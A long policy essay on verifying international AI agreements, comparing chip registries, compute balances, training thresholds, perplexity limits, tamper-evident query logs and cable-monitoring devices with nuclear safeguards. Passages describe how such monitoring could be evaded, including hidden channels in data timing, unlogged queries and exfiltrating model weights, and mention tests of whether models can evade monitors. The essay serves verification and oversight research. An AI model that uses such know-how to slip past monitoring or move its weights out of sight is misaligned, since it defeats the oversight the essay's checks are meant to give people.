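*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out how states could check compliance with rules on computing that uses thousands of chips for several months. For declared uses, inspectors would check that the computation ran as the operator claims, and that the models, data and code have the properties the agreement requires. For undeclared uses, they would check that known data centres have no unexplained activity and that nobody has a hidden data centre. The IAEA makes a similar distinction between a correct declaration and a complete one. For chips, as for nuclear material, counting cannot complete the search for hidden sites.

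In a chip registry, the manufacturer would give each chip a number and report its first buyer, and every later owner would report selling, moving or scrapping it. The checker could then work out how many chips each site should have from its opening stock, arrivals and departures. Because chips can be counted individually, the number found should match that figure exactly.

To test the registry, inspectors would visit sites, pick chips at random from the list, find them in the racks and compare the serial numbers. If 100 of the 10,000 chips at a site were missing, 228 checks would give a 90 per cent chance of noticing at least one gap, according to the IAEA's sampling formula. Inspectors could then seal the racks. Ansari argues that hardware for such agreements should meet the same standard as IAEA equipment, which must reveal tampering but need not make it impossible.

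Between visits, a chip could help confirm its location. A server at a known place would send it a random number, the chip would sign the number with its secret key, and the server would time the reply. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is no more than 300 km from the server. The real distance is shorter, because signals in cables are slower than light and signing takes time. The method only places the chip within a circle around the server, but that may be enough to show that it is still in the region its owner declared.

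Power meters would give a rough, continuous measure of how much computing a site is doing. Training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kWh a day, according to a figure Ansari cites, or 150 kW on average. A site with 10,000 chips, each drawing about 1 kW including cooling, would use 240,000 kWh a day, and a meter could easily show whether it was busy or idle. But climate simulation and financial modelling also use a lot of power, and Ansari found no published study of how often someone relying on power readings would mistake such work for AI training.

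The most informative check is to repeat some of the work. For an advisor, the operator would record each question and answer, the version of the model and the random numbers used in the computation. After the operator had committed to these records, the checker would choose a few at random, re-run them on separate chips that both sides trusted, and compare the results. For training, the checker would re-run short stretches between saved copies of the model. A machine could make the comparison, so nobody from a rival state would have to read the questions. West German negotiators sought similar limits on nuclear inspectors' access in 1970.

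Re-running a computation does not always give the same output. Chips round their results, and many chips working together may add numbers in a different order each time, so small differences can build up until the model chooses a different word. Baker and colleagues outline ways to control this. The checker also needs to know that the sampled work adds up to everything the site did, so Baker and colleagues combine re-running with an estimate of the total from power meters and other sensors.

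### How much of this is ready

Ansari rates 20 hardware methods on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" methods have working systems or functional prototypes. "Near-term" methods need engineering but no fundamental research, and methods that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype. The lowest rating is "speculative". The table gives the ratings for monitoring methods.

| Method | What it measures | Rating |
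|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and technical records | Chip-hours, types of chip, network traffic | Currently deployable |
| Classifying workloads from power and network data | Whether a site is training AI or doing other work | Currently deployable where the operator cooperates, otherwise near-term |
| Checking customers' identities | Who is using the chips | Near-term |
| Power monitoring | Roughly how much computing a site does | Currently deployable; near-term for recognising AI work |
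| Meters built into chips | Number of operations | Requires R&D |

The classifiers have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model, but in data centres whose operators were cooperating. Built-in meters would be the closest equivalent to weighing plutonium. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has counters for operations, memory use and power, but its designers meant them for finding faults, not for convincing a foreign government. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take chip companies 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, a total of five and a half to eight years in which the technology may change a great deal. Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty needs most are the least mature.

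Baker and colleagues reach a similar view by another route. They describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance without the others:

- security features inside the chips, which record what the chips do
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power and other physical signs, combined with re-running
- programmes for whistleblowers
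- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They think the hardware layers need substantial research before states can rely on them, but the layers that depend on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. Testimony and intelligence are available now, but an inspectorate has to judge whether each source is honest and well informed. The methods that would replace this judgment with a measurement mostly don't exist yet.

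Even finished hardware would settle only a technical question. Baker and colleagues point out that a checker might prove a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train, but governments would still need a separate analysis of whether that number was related to the danger they were worried about.

### Training thresholds as significant quantities

The EU's AI Act already contains a threshold that resembles a significant quantity. A general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and its developer must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Like the 8 kg figure for plutonium, the threshold was set in advance and applies to everyone, so no official has to judge what a developer intends.

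This number has a weaker basis, because training operations only indirectly indicate what a model can do. Ansari lists three assumptions behind the European threshold: that the operations can be measured or reported reliably, that the number separates risky models from safer ones, and that it will keep doing so. All three are doubtful. Developers supply the figures themselves, and the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have not set up any independent technical way to check them.

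Experts want to move the threshold in opposite directions. Erben and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, recommended raising the European figure to 10²⁶ and reviewing it regularly. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, treated 10²⁶ as a starting point when it supported SB 53, a Californian law on AI developers, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for regulating large developers. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, justified the lower figure on 4 December by saying that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he added that relying on the higher threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, outside regulation.

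Both recommendations make sense because they address different trends, but a single threshold can't satisfy both. Developers keep using more computation, so a threshold meant to spare ordinary models has to rise. A threshold meant to catch dangerous models has to fall, because better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability.

Better algorithms can greatly reduce the number of operations needed for a given ability. If they halve that number every year, a model that took 10²⁵ operations at the start would take about 1.3 × 10²⁴ three years later, one eighth as many.

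Computation used to answer questions weakens the threshold further. A model can reason at length before it replies, which often improves the answer but adds nothing to the training total, so a model that reasons for an hour counts the same under a training threshold as one that answers immediately. This matters a great deal for a shared advisor, since governments would presumably use most of their computation for answers.

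McCandlish's disclosure also worried people who had hoped to base international agreements on monitoring large computing sites. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) feared that computers too small for anyone to monitor might soon be powerful enough to be dangerous. At 40 per cent use, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second would reach 10²⁶ operations in under ten months. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covered most of the year's Claude models, so the strongest ones may well have used more. That correction is fair, but the problem remains, because checkers have to find and watch more places if a dangerous system needs fewer chips.

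A threshold can still help as a first filter, since it is easy to apply and shows regulators where to look. But it would need to be revised at least every few years. The AI Act allows for updates but includes no formula for them, so each revision will have to be negotiated.

### Limits on what a model can do

If training computation is a poor guide to ability, regulators could try to measure ability more directly. In November 2026 OpenAI, the company that develops the GPT models, proposed doing this with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. At each point in a test text, the model gives a probability p to the token that actually comes next. The log-perplexity, often called the loss, is the average of −ln p over the whole text:

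log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Perfect prediction would give a log-perplexity of zero. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50 per cent would score ln 2, or about 0.69.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that developers could use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his suggestion that developers commit to "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which they would not cross until they had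 reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed the idea as company policy. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would follow a breach. Their proposal has a unit of measurement but lacks the significant quantity, inspectors and non-compliance procedure that nuclear safeguards have.

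Perplexity has an advantage over counting operations. When better algorithms let a developer train a stronger model with the same computation, perplexity usually falls, so a limit on perplexity would reflect the improvement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment making this point by a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

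Unlike two laboratories' measurements of the same plutonium, however, the scores are hard to compare between companies, because each company divides text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models predict the same 100-word passage equally well, and the values of −ln p add up to 120 for each. If one model divides the passage into 130 tokens, its score is 120/130, or 0.92. If the other divides it into 170, its score is 0.71. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put its models much closer to any limit. Developers could avoid this difficulty by dividing the total by the number of characters instead, but they would also have to agree on a test text, since OpenAI took its own from its private code.

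A limit must also leave time to respond. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the change may be partly a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI has acknowledged that its test text is small.

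### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It does not measure what the model gains afterwards, when developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, to teach it to solve problems and write code.

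*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan supported this with OpenAI's models. The scores below come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability on which higher is better.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
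| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable of the four. Kaplan concluded that a model's loss indicates the likely minimum of its capabilities, but not the maximum. Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining could push developers towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, which might be less safe.

This is a strong objection to using loss alone, and independent evidence supports it. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the models became far more useful. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares models that anyone can download and finds that, among those with the same perplexity, abilities still improved about half as fast as those of the best such models, with a likely range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the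 same were true of the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. That might still greatly help people who need time to develop safeguards. Pachocki had proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so the two scientists disagree less than their essays might suggest.

Kaplan would use a capability score measured after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would verify the results. These measures should describe a model's ability better than a single number, but somebody would have to choose the tests and interpret the combined results. The IAEA faced a similar choice when it moved from fixed inspection criteria to plans for whole states.

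States that share an advisor could use any of these measures to limit its capability, but they could not tell from such a limit whether anyone had broken the rule on civilian use. A model's perplexity is the same whether a health ministry or an army asks the questions, and a weak advisor could still help a general plan a supply route. A checker monitoring a finished advisor would have to follow what its chips do from day to day.

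### Balancing the computation

A checker could draw up a balance for computation much as inspectors do for plutonium, by comparing the work that the chips performed with the work that the operator declared. Suppose the advisor runs on 10,000 chips. Each can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and on average they achieve 40 per cent of this. In 30 days, or 2.592 million seconds, they perform

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations

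The cost of an answer depends on its length and on the size of the model. A model's parameters are the numbers it learned in training, and for each token it performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, with every parameter that it uses. If it uses 10¹² parameters and a long answer takes 10,000 tokens, the answer costs 2 × 10¹² × 10,000, or 2 × 10¹⁶ operations. This would keep one chip busy for 50 seconds. A month's balance might then look like this:

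| Entry | Operations (× 10²³) |
|---|---|
| Work performed, according to the meters | 103.7 |
| 480 million declared answers | 96.0 |
| Declared tests and maintenance | 6.5 |
| Unaccounted for | 1.2 |

The unexplained work would be enough for six million long answers. But if the meters have an error of 1 per cent, the standard deviation of the gap (σ) is about 1.04 × 10²³ operations, and an honest operator would show a gap at least as large as the unexplained work about one month in eight. By the formula for detectable loss (3.29 × error × throughput), the checker could reliably detect only shortfalls of about 3.4 × 10²³ operations or more, which is enough for about 17 million long answers.

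The 1 per cent error is optimistic, because Baker and colleagues still list estimating how much work a site should achieve, and how much power it should use, as open research problems. With a 5 per cent error, the smallest detectable shortfall would be about 85 million answers. A daily balance would help to expose a sudden burst of activity, but even with a 1 per cent error the checker could miss more than half a million answers in a day. Detecting a single undeclared answer in the monthly balance would require meters accurate to about one part in 1.7 billion.

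The same balance works well for detecting hidden training. A training run of 10²⁵ operations would take almost all of this site's work for the month, about 29 times the detectable shortfall. The site could grow to about 290,000 chips before a month's measurement error could hide a run of that size. Training is easier to detect than a forbidden answer because training a large model takes as many operations as producing hundreds of millions of answers, while a single forbidden answer might be enough to matter.

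A gap in the computing balance is also harder to clear up than a gap in a plutonium account. At Tokai, the operator could open the gloveboxes and recover the missing powder. Computing operations leave nothing to recover, so the operator would have to produce a record of the unexplained work. Such records can be tested by re-running a small random sample of the declared answers. If one answer in a hundred were false, a sample of 229 would have a 90 per cent chance of including a false one, and 100 chips could re-run it in about two minutes. The test would confirm that the chips did what the operator declared, but it would not catch a forbidden question that the operator had recorded accurately.

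A checker could therefore use a compute balance to detect large-scale undeclared use of the advisor, or the training of a new model on the same chips, but not to find out what an answer was for. A health ministry's 10,000-token plan for keeping vaccines cold and an army's 10,000-token plan for supplying a brigade each take 2 × 10¹⁶ operations, and neither moves any chips.

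## Counting queries, tokens and information

A checker who cannot tell from the computation what an answer was for might learn more from the queries and answers themselves. The advisor's operator can number every query and record it, with its answer, before the answer leaves the data centre. The entries can then be counted individually, like nuclear material in item form, such as fuel assemblies. If the month's last entry is number 480,000,000, the log should contain exactly 480 million entries, with no measurement error that could conceal a missing one.

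### A log that nobody can secretly rewrite

If questions were only numbered, the operator could replace an awkward one with a harmless one, or delete it and renumber the rest. A hash chain makes both changes visible. A hash function turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length, called a digest. SHA-256, which is widely used, produces a 256-bit digest. The same text always gives the same digest, moving one comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a digest.

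*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version. Each entry stores the digest of the entry before it, and its own digest covers that number as well as its own text:

digest of entry n = hash(text of entry n, digest of entry n − 1)

The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed word instead. To check the log, a program recalculates every digest from the beginning and reports the position of the first mismatch.

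Suppose an operator wants to disguise entry 2 in a log of three entries. If the operator changes the text, the recalculated digest no longer matches the stored one. The operator can replace the stored digest too, but entry 3 still contains the old one, so the two entries no longer match. Deleting entry 2 doesn't help either, because entry 3 would then follow entry 1 but still contain the digest of entry 2.

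An operator who controls the whole log could recalculate every digest from entry 2 onwards and produce a false log with no mismatches. Cutting off the last few entries would also leave a valid, shorter chain. To detect such changes, outsiders have to keep copies of the newest digest. If the operator sends it to every member state each hour, along with the number of entries, any of them can later expose a rewritten log. The digest is 32 bytes long and does not reveal what the other states asked.

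*NovaFabric* (2026) traces this well-established method to Haber and Stornetta, who linked digests to prove when documents existed. Schneier and Kelsey adapted it so that an intruder who took over a computer could not secretly alter entries made before the break-in. Crosby and Wallach arranged the digests in a tree, in which each digest combines two from the level below. A checker can then confirm that an entry belongs to the log without recalculating the whole chain. For 480 million entries, this takes about 29 digests, or less than a kilobyte of data. A state could therefore show an inspector one exchange and prove that it came from the log without revealing its other questions.

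Logging also takes very little computing time. In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) tested a hash-chained log for AI-assisted work by making four kinds of change to it in 2,000 random trials, and the software detected every one. This result follows from the mathematics, so the test mainly shows that the software works as intended. The more useful finding is that protecting each entry took only tens of microseconds. At 50 microseconds each, a month's 480 million entries would occupy one processor for less than seven hours.

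### What a perfect log leaves out

An intact chain shows that nobody has altered or removed an entry since outsiders received the digest, but not that the operator logged every query. If the operator answers a question outside the logging system, the chain stays valid, just as a material balance still closes when a state never declares some of its uranium. A compute balance limits how much an operator could hide, but even with accurate meters it could miss more than half a million long answers in a day.

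Certificate Transparency, a public record of the certificates that identify websites, deals with a similar problem. According to *NovaFabric*, it uses tamper-evident logs across the whole internet. Major web browsers reject certificates that come without evidence of logging, so website owners have a strong reason to log theirs. This works because browser users want protection from false certificates. An official who asks the advisor a forbidden question wants no record of it, and will not complain if the answer arrives without a receipt. The other states would therefore need some control over the data centre's outgoing connections to stop any answer from leaving before it was logged.

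Even a complete log covers only one advisor. It would not include questions a state put to another company's model, or to a stolen copy of the advisor running on hidden chips. A model with 10¹² parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a bank card. Searching for such a copy would be like searching for an undeclared enrichment plant, except that the copy is much smaller and easier to duplicate.

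### Looking for a significant quantity

A checker can use a log to count exactly how many queries a state has made, but not to determine how many would be too many, because answers are not interchangeable as kilograms of plutonium are. A health ministry running a national vaccination campaign might ask 200,000 questions in a year, while an army might need the answer to only one. The ministry would exceed a limit of 1,000 queries within two days, while the army could get its answer without reaching the limit.

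Counting tokens makes the comparison with nuclear material even weaker, because a decisive answer can be very short. The name of a harbour may take two tokens, while the vaccine plan takes 10,000. Low thresholds for plutonium would cost the IAEA money and cause more false alarms, but they would make it harder to obtain enough for a bomb. A token limit low enough to block the harbour's name would also block every useful civilian answer.

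Sorting queries by subject before counting them would help, but somebody would have to decide what each one was about. A state can also spread a forbidden project over many questions that each look harmless.

### Measuring information in bits

Information theory offers a more refined unit than the token. In 1948 the American mathematician Claude Shannon proposed measuring a message by how improbable it was to the person receiving it. If the receiver gave the message a probability p, its information content is

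information = log₂(1/p) bits

A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information if yes and no seemed equally likely beforehand. Each such answer halves the remaining possibilities, so 20 answers can pick out one option from 2²⁰, or 1,048,576.

An engineer with about a million candidate alloys for a turbine blade, testing one a day, would need nearly 2,900 years to try them all. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions to an advisor that knew the answer would identify the best alloy, and the replies would total 20 bits. Dividing a model's log-perplexity by ln 2 gives bits per token, which comes to about 1.1 for the OpenAI model that scored 0.76. If the vaccine plan is about as predictable as OpenAI's test text, its 10,000 tokens carry about 11,000 bits, 550 times as many as the answers about the alloy.

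The number of bits in an answer also depends on what the recipient already knows. An engineer who was 99 per cent sure that the answer was yes gains only 0.014 bits from hearing it, while one who thought yes and no equally likely gains a whole bit. The mass of a piece of plutonium, by contrast, does not depend on who holds it. To measure an answer in bits, the checker would have to estimate what each state knew beforehand. Governments would be reluctant to reveal this, and rivals could dispute the estimate as easily as they dispute one another's intentions.

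Even if everyone agreed on the probabilities, Shannon's measure would ignore how useful an answer is. He developed his theory for telephone and telegraph lines and deliberately left meaning out of it. A "yes" carries one bit whether the question is about a lecture timetable or a radar station, as long as "yes" and "no" were equally likely.

Mathematics is a more extreme case. A theorem follows from its axioms, so a reasoner with unlimited computation could find its proof by listing every possible proof in order of length and checking each one. A proof from the advisor would give such a reasoner no information, because it could not have turned out otherwise, even though a human mathematician might have spent a career looking for it.

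The same is true of factoring. Writing down the number 8,633 fixes its two factors, 89 and 97, and a person can find them with a little patience. A common form of encryption uses 617-digit numbers, which no published method can factor in a practical amount of time. One factor would fill only a few lines of text, but anyone who had it could read messages that the encryption was meant to protect.

A checker might respond by measuring the computation that an answer saves its reader. This would correctly give the proof and the factor high scores. But an answer that identifies a new antibiotic could save just as much computation, so a high score would not indicate a forbidden use. Some decisive answers would also score low, because the asker could have worked them out in an afternoon but lacked the time. And nobody can measure how long a state would have taken without help.

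### Guarding a known set of secrets

Counting information works much better when the people guarding it know in advance what to protect. Suppose a hospital has recorded whether each of 10,000 patients has a certain disease. Researchers may ask how many patients in any group have it, but not whether a particular patient does. The secret is then 10,000 yes-or-no facts, or at most 10,000 bits.

An exact reply to one of these questions is a whole number from 0 to 10,000, so it can carry at most log₂ 10,001, or about 13.3 bits. Nobody could be sure of recovering an arbitrary list from fewer than 753 replies. The hospital can calculate this threshold without knowing anything about the researchers, but it protects only the list as a whole. A researcher can expose one patient with two questions, by asking about a ward and then about the same ward without that patient.

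The hospital could add a random error to each reply. *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* (Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim, 2003) shows that if the errors are much smaller than √n, where n is the number of patients, an attacker can reconstruct nearly the whole list with a practical amount of computation. The attacker asks about on the order of n(log n)² randomly chosen groups, then searches for a list that fits all the replies. Any list that differs from the true one in many places would give a clearly different count for at least one group, so a list that fits must be nearly right. With 10,000 patients, √n is 100, so the hospital has to accept errors of roughly that size or limit the number of questions.

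Three years later Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith turned this trade-off into a system of accounts, known as differential privacy. It compares the real database with one in which a single patient's record is different. For every possible reply, the method must satisfy

probability with the real record ≤ e^ε × probability with the changed record

and the same inequality with the two records swapped. The number ε measures the privacy lost. If it is small, the reply would have been almost as likely whatever the patient's record contained, so it reveals little about that patient. For a count, the hospital can meet the condition by adding a random error with an average size of 1/ε. If ε is 0.01, the average error is 100 patients.

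Under the simplest rule, basic composition, the losses from separate queries add up, so 100 queries at 0.01 each use up a budget of 1, and the hospital must then stop answering. Together, the 100 replies can multiply the odds that a particular patient has the disease by at most e¹, or about 2.72. Someone who already knew every other record and put the chance at 10 per cent could raise that estimate to no more than 23 per cent. If a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the bound is acceptable, a more careful calculation gives a loss of about 0.54 for the same 100 queries.

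This comes close to what a checker would want from an advisor. The hospital counts every question against the budget, whoever asks it and for whatever reason, so the limit holds even if the researcher is lying. The researchers have to share one budget because they could otherwise pool their replies. Somebody still has to choose the total, and a budget of 1 is a convention, like the 8 kg figure for plutonium. Once the total is chosen, the hospital only has to add up how much of it the questions have used.

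An advisor's operator could not set such a budget for military knowledge, because nobody can list in advance everything the advisor might say that would help an army. Civilian work would also require much of it. The random errors are another problem, because a medical study can tolerate a count that is wrong by 100 in 10,000, but a doctor cannot use a randomly altered dose, nor an engineer randomly altered plans for a bridge.

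### Copying a model from its answers

AI developers also protect the ability of their own models, which they can specify in advance. A rival can copy some of this ability by training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, a technique called distillation. One answer conveys very little of what a model can do, so the rival needs a great many answers, which makes a large volume of queries evidence of copying.

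In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) puts the amount at billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since late 2024. Anthropic has published more detailed counts for its Claude models. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives figures for three companies, Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports a later count for Alibaba, and Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) gives a larger one.

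| Company accused | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before late February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Before late February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Before late February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |

The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so the last two figures should not be added together.

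A limit on each account could miss a campaign that is obvious from the total, provided that somebody can tell which accounts belong together. The 28.8 million exchanges came from more than 25,000 accounts over 45 days, or about 26 a day for each account, which a busy office worker could easily send. At the later peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million queries a day between them. Each account averaged roughly one query every 100 seconds, day and night, which is much harder to mistake for a person working at a desk.

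Anthropic linked the accounts partly through network addresses, payment methods and synchronised timing. It also examined the prompts, one of which typically asked the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, a request any customer might make. The company became suspicious because variations of this prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. The volume was a reason to investigate, much as a large MUF is at a plutonium plant, and investigators used other evidence to establish what they had found.

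A single threshold would also be hard to set because the figures vary so widely. DeepSeek's campaign was about a thousandth the size of the largest one attributed to Alibaba. On an advisor that gives 480 million answers a month, 150,000 exchanges would be 0.03 per cent of one month's work, and many honest ministries would use more. The three agencies therefore recommend watching for several patterns at once, including new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and subscriptions with far more traffic than their price would suggest. They also want AI companies and cloud providers to compare records, because the copyists divide their queries among several providers. A shared advisor with a single log would not have that problem.

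Counting sometimes gave a timely warning. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too. Anthropic agrees that the technique is often legitimate, and says that developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is therefore partly about whether the distillation was permitted, which counting exchanges cannot settle. States sharing an advisor could settle this beforehand by banning all copying of it. The checker would then only have to show that copying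 had taken place, not what the copy was for.

A thief might prefer to take the model's parameters directly, and counting bytes can help guard against this. If the data centre's outgoing line were limited to 10 gigabytes a day, sending a 2-terabyte file of parameters would take 200 days, which would give inspectors something like a conversion time. But a large advisor needs a faster line. Sixteen million long answers a day, at about 40 kilobytes each, come to 640 gigabytes, and a line with that capacity could send the whole file in just over three days.

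### A discovery that serves defence and attack

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven areas, including distillation, cyber operations and the development of conventional weapons. Copying a model by distillation takes a great many answers, but other kinds of misuse may take very few. For example, a weapons designer stuck on one problem may need only one good reply.

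On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced a discovery of this decisive kind. While testing unreleased models, each company had independently found flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The flaws come from the mathematics of the methods, so they are as old as the methods. The companies told the American government, restricted access to the findings and did not say which algorithms were affected. They see no immediate threat to the public.

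The mathematics behind such a weakness can lead a bank to replace the affected system or help a spy try to read the bank's messages. The companies tried to help only the defenders by urging everyone to move to newer standards while keeping the methods secret. That was probably sensible, since a bank can change its software without knowing how an attack works. But dividing the result this way required somebody to understand it, work out who could use each part and decide what to publish. The companies consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when.

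The size of the result would not have helped them decide. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks found with one of its models. One seriously weakened HAWK, a newly designed scheme for digital signatures. The other worked against AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, but only in a version with some steps removed. Anthropic published both and noted that neither affected any system in use. The companies withheld the December findings, which concern cryptography that people rely on every day. The same page of mathematics about HAWK would have been far more dangerous if banks had already adopted the scheme.

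Nobody could have put the December weaknesses on a list of secrets to protect either, because nobody was known to have found them. A hospital can set a privacy budget because it already holds the records, but an advisor's operator would have to set one for discoveries the advisor had not yet made.

The two separate discoveries also show how little one log can cover, since a record of every query at Anthropic would have contained nothing about the work at OpenAI. The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If Goldwasser is right, a state that never asked a shared advisor about cryptography might still learn of the weaknesses elsewhere.

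The announcement is also relevant to the log's own security. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards that NIST, the American standards institute, issued to resist quantum computers. One of those standards builds digital signatures from ordinary hash functions, including SHA-256, so hash chains are probably safe. An operator who signed the log's digests with an older kind of signature would be wise to replace it.

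The companies are also moving their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned, and their critical systems even sooner, to make the result less useful to anyone who learns of it. If the weaknesses affect encryption, this will not protect messages that somebody has already intercepted and stored.

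## An accounting scheme for a shared advisor worked through

Suppose five states share an advisor and want the strictest accounting they can devise, modeled on nuclear safeguards. They house the advisor at one declared site with 625 registered chips, where it answers a million questions a day, a sixteenth of the traffic in the earlier examples. A jointly owned operator runs the site, much as the Acheson-Lilienthal group wanted one authority to run the dangerous nuclear plants, and all five states send inspectors. Each question must come from the account of a named official in a named ministry.

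| Part of the scheme | What the inspectors do | What they can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Registered chips | Count the chips and check their serial numbers | Every declared chip is on the site |
| Controlled cables | Confirm that all outgoing data pass through a recording device | Answers leave only by routes the inspectors can check |
| Query log | Compare its newest digest with the copies that the five states hold | Nobody has altered or removed an entry |
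| Registered askers | Match each entry with an account | Which ministry's account asked the question |
| Reconciliation | Compare the log with the outgoing data and the metered work, and re-run a random sample | The log covers nearly everything the chips did |

Even with meters accurate to 1 per cent, a day's compute balance could miss about 36,000 long answers, so the inspectors would rely mainly on monitoring the data passing through the cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a suitable recording device. It would compute digests of all the data entering and leaving the site and send the inspectors only the digests, while the operator kept the data. An inspector could later pick a digest and require the operator to produce the matching data. If those data contained an answer with no entry in the log,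 the inspectors would have found an unlogged use. The operator would also receive a copy of everything the device sent out, and could check that the device was not passing secrets to a foreign government.

Someone might still hide a message in the timing of the data or in unused fields. The device would overwrite those fields and change the timing, but some leakage would probably remain. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, thinks that keeping hidden channels below kilobits per second is much more achievable than closing them completely. At one kilobit per second, smuggling out the advisor's 2 terabytes of parameters would take about 500 years and a 40-kilobyte answer would take more than five minutes, but the name of a harbour would take only a fraction of a second.

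RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that a very secure site for answering questions could use technology that already works. But its design is meant to stop foreign governments from stealing a model, not to convince them that the site keeps honest accounts. Engineers have built prototypes of the cable devices, according to MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, but David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, judged on 1 December that the technical tools for verifying an AI treaty were not ready to deploy. IFP, an American think tank, wants a consortium to organise the construction of a fully verifiable data centre.

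### Unlogged use

The five states could apply the phrase "for purposes unknown" to the advisor by treating any unlogged use as a violation, whatever its purpose. Inspectors who found an unlogged answer would not have to show that an army had received it.

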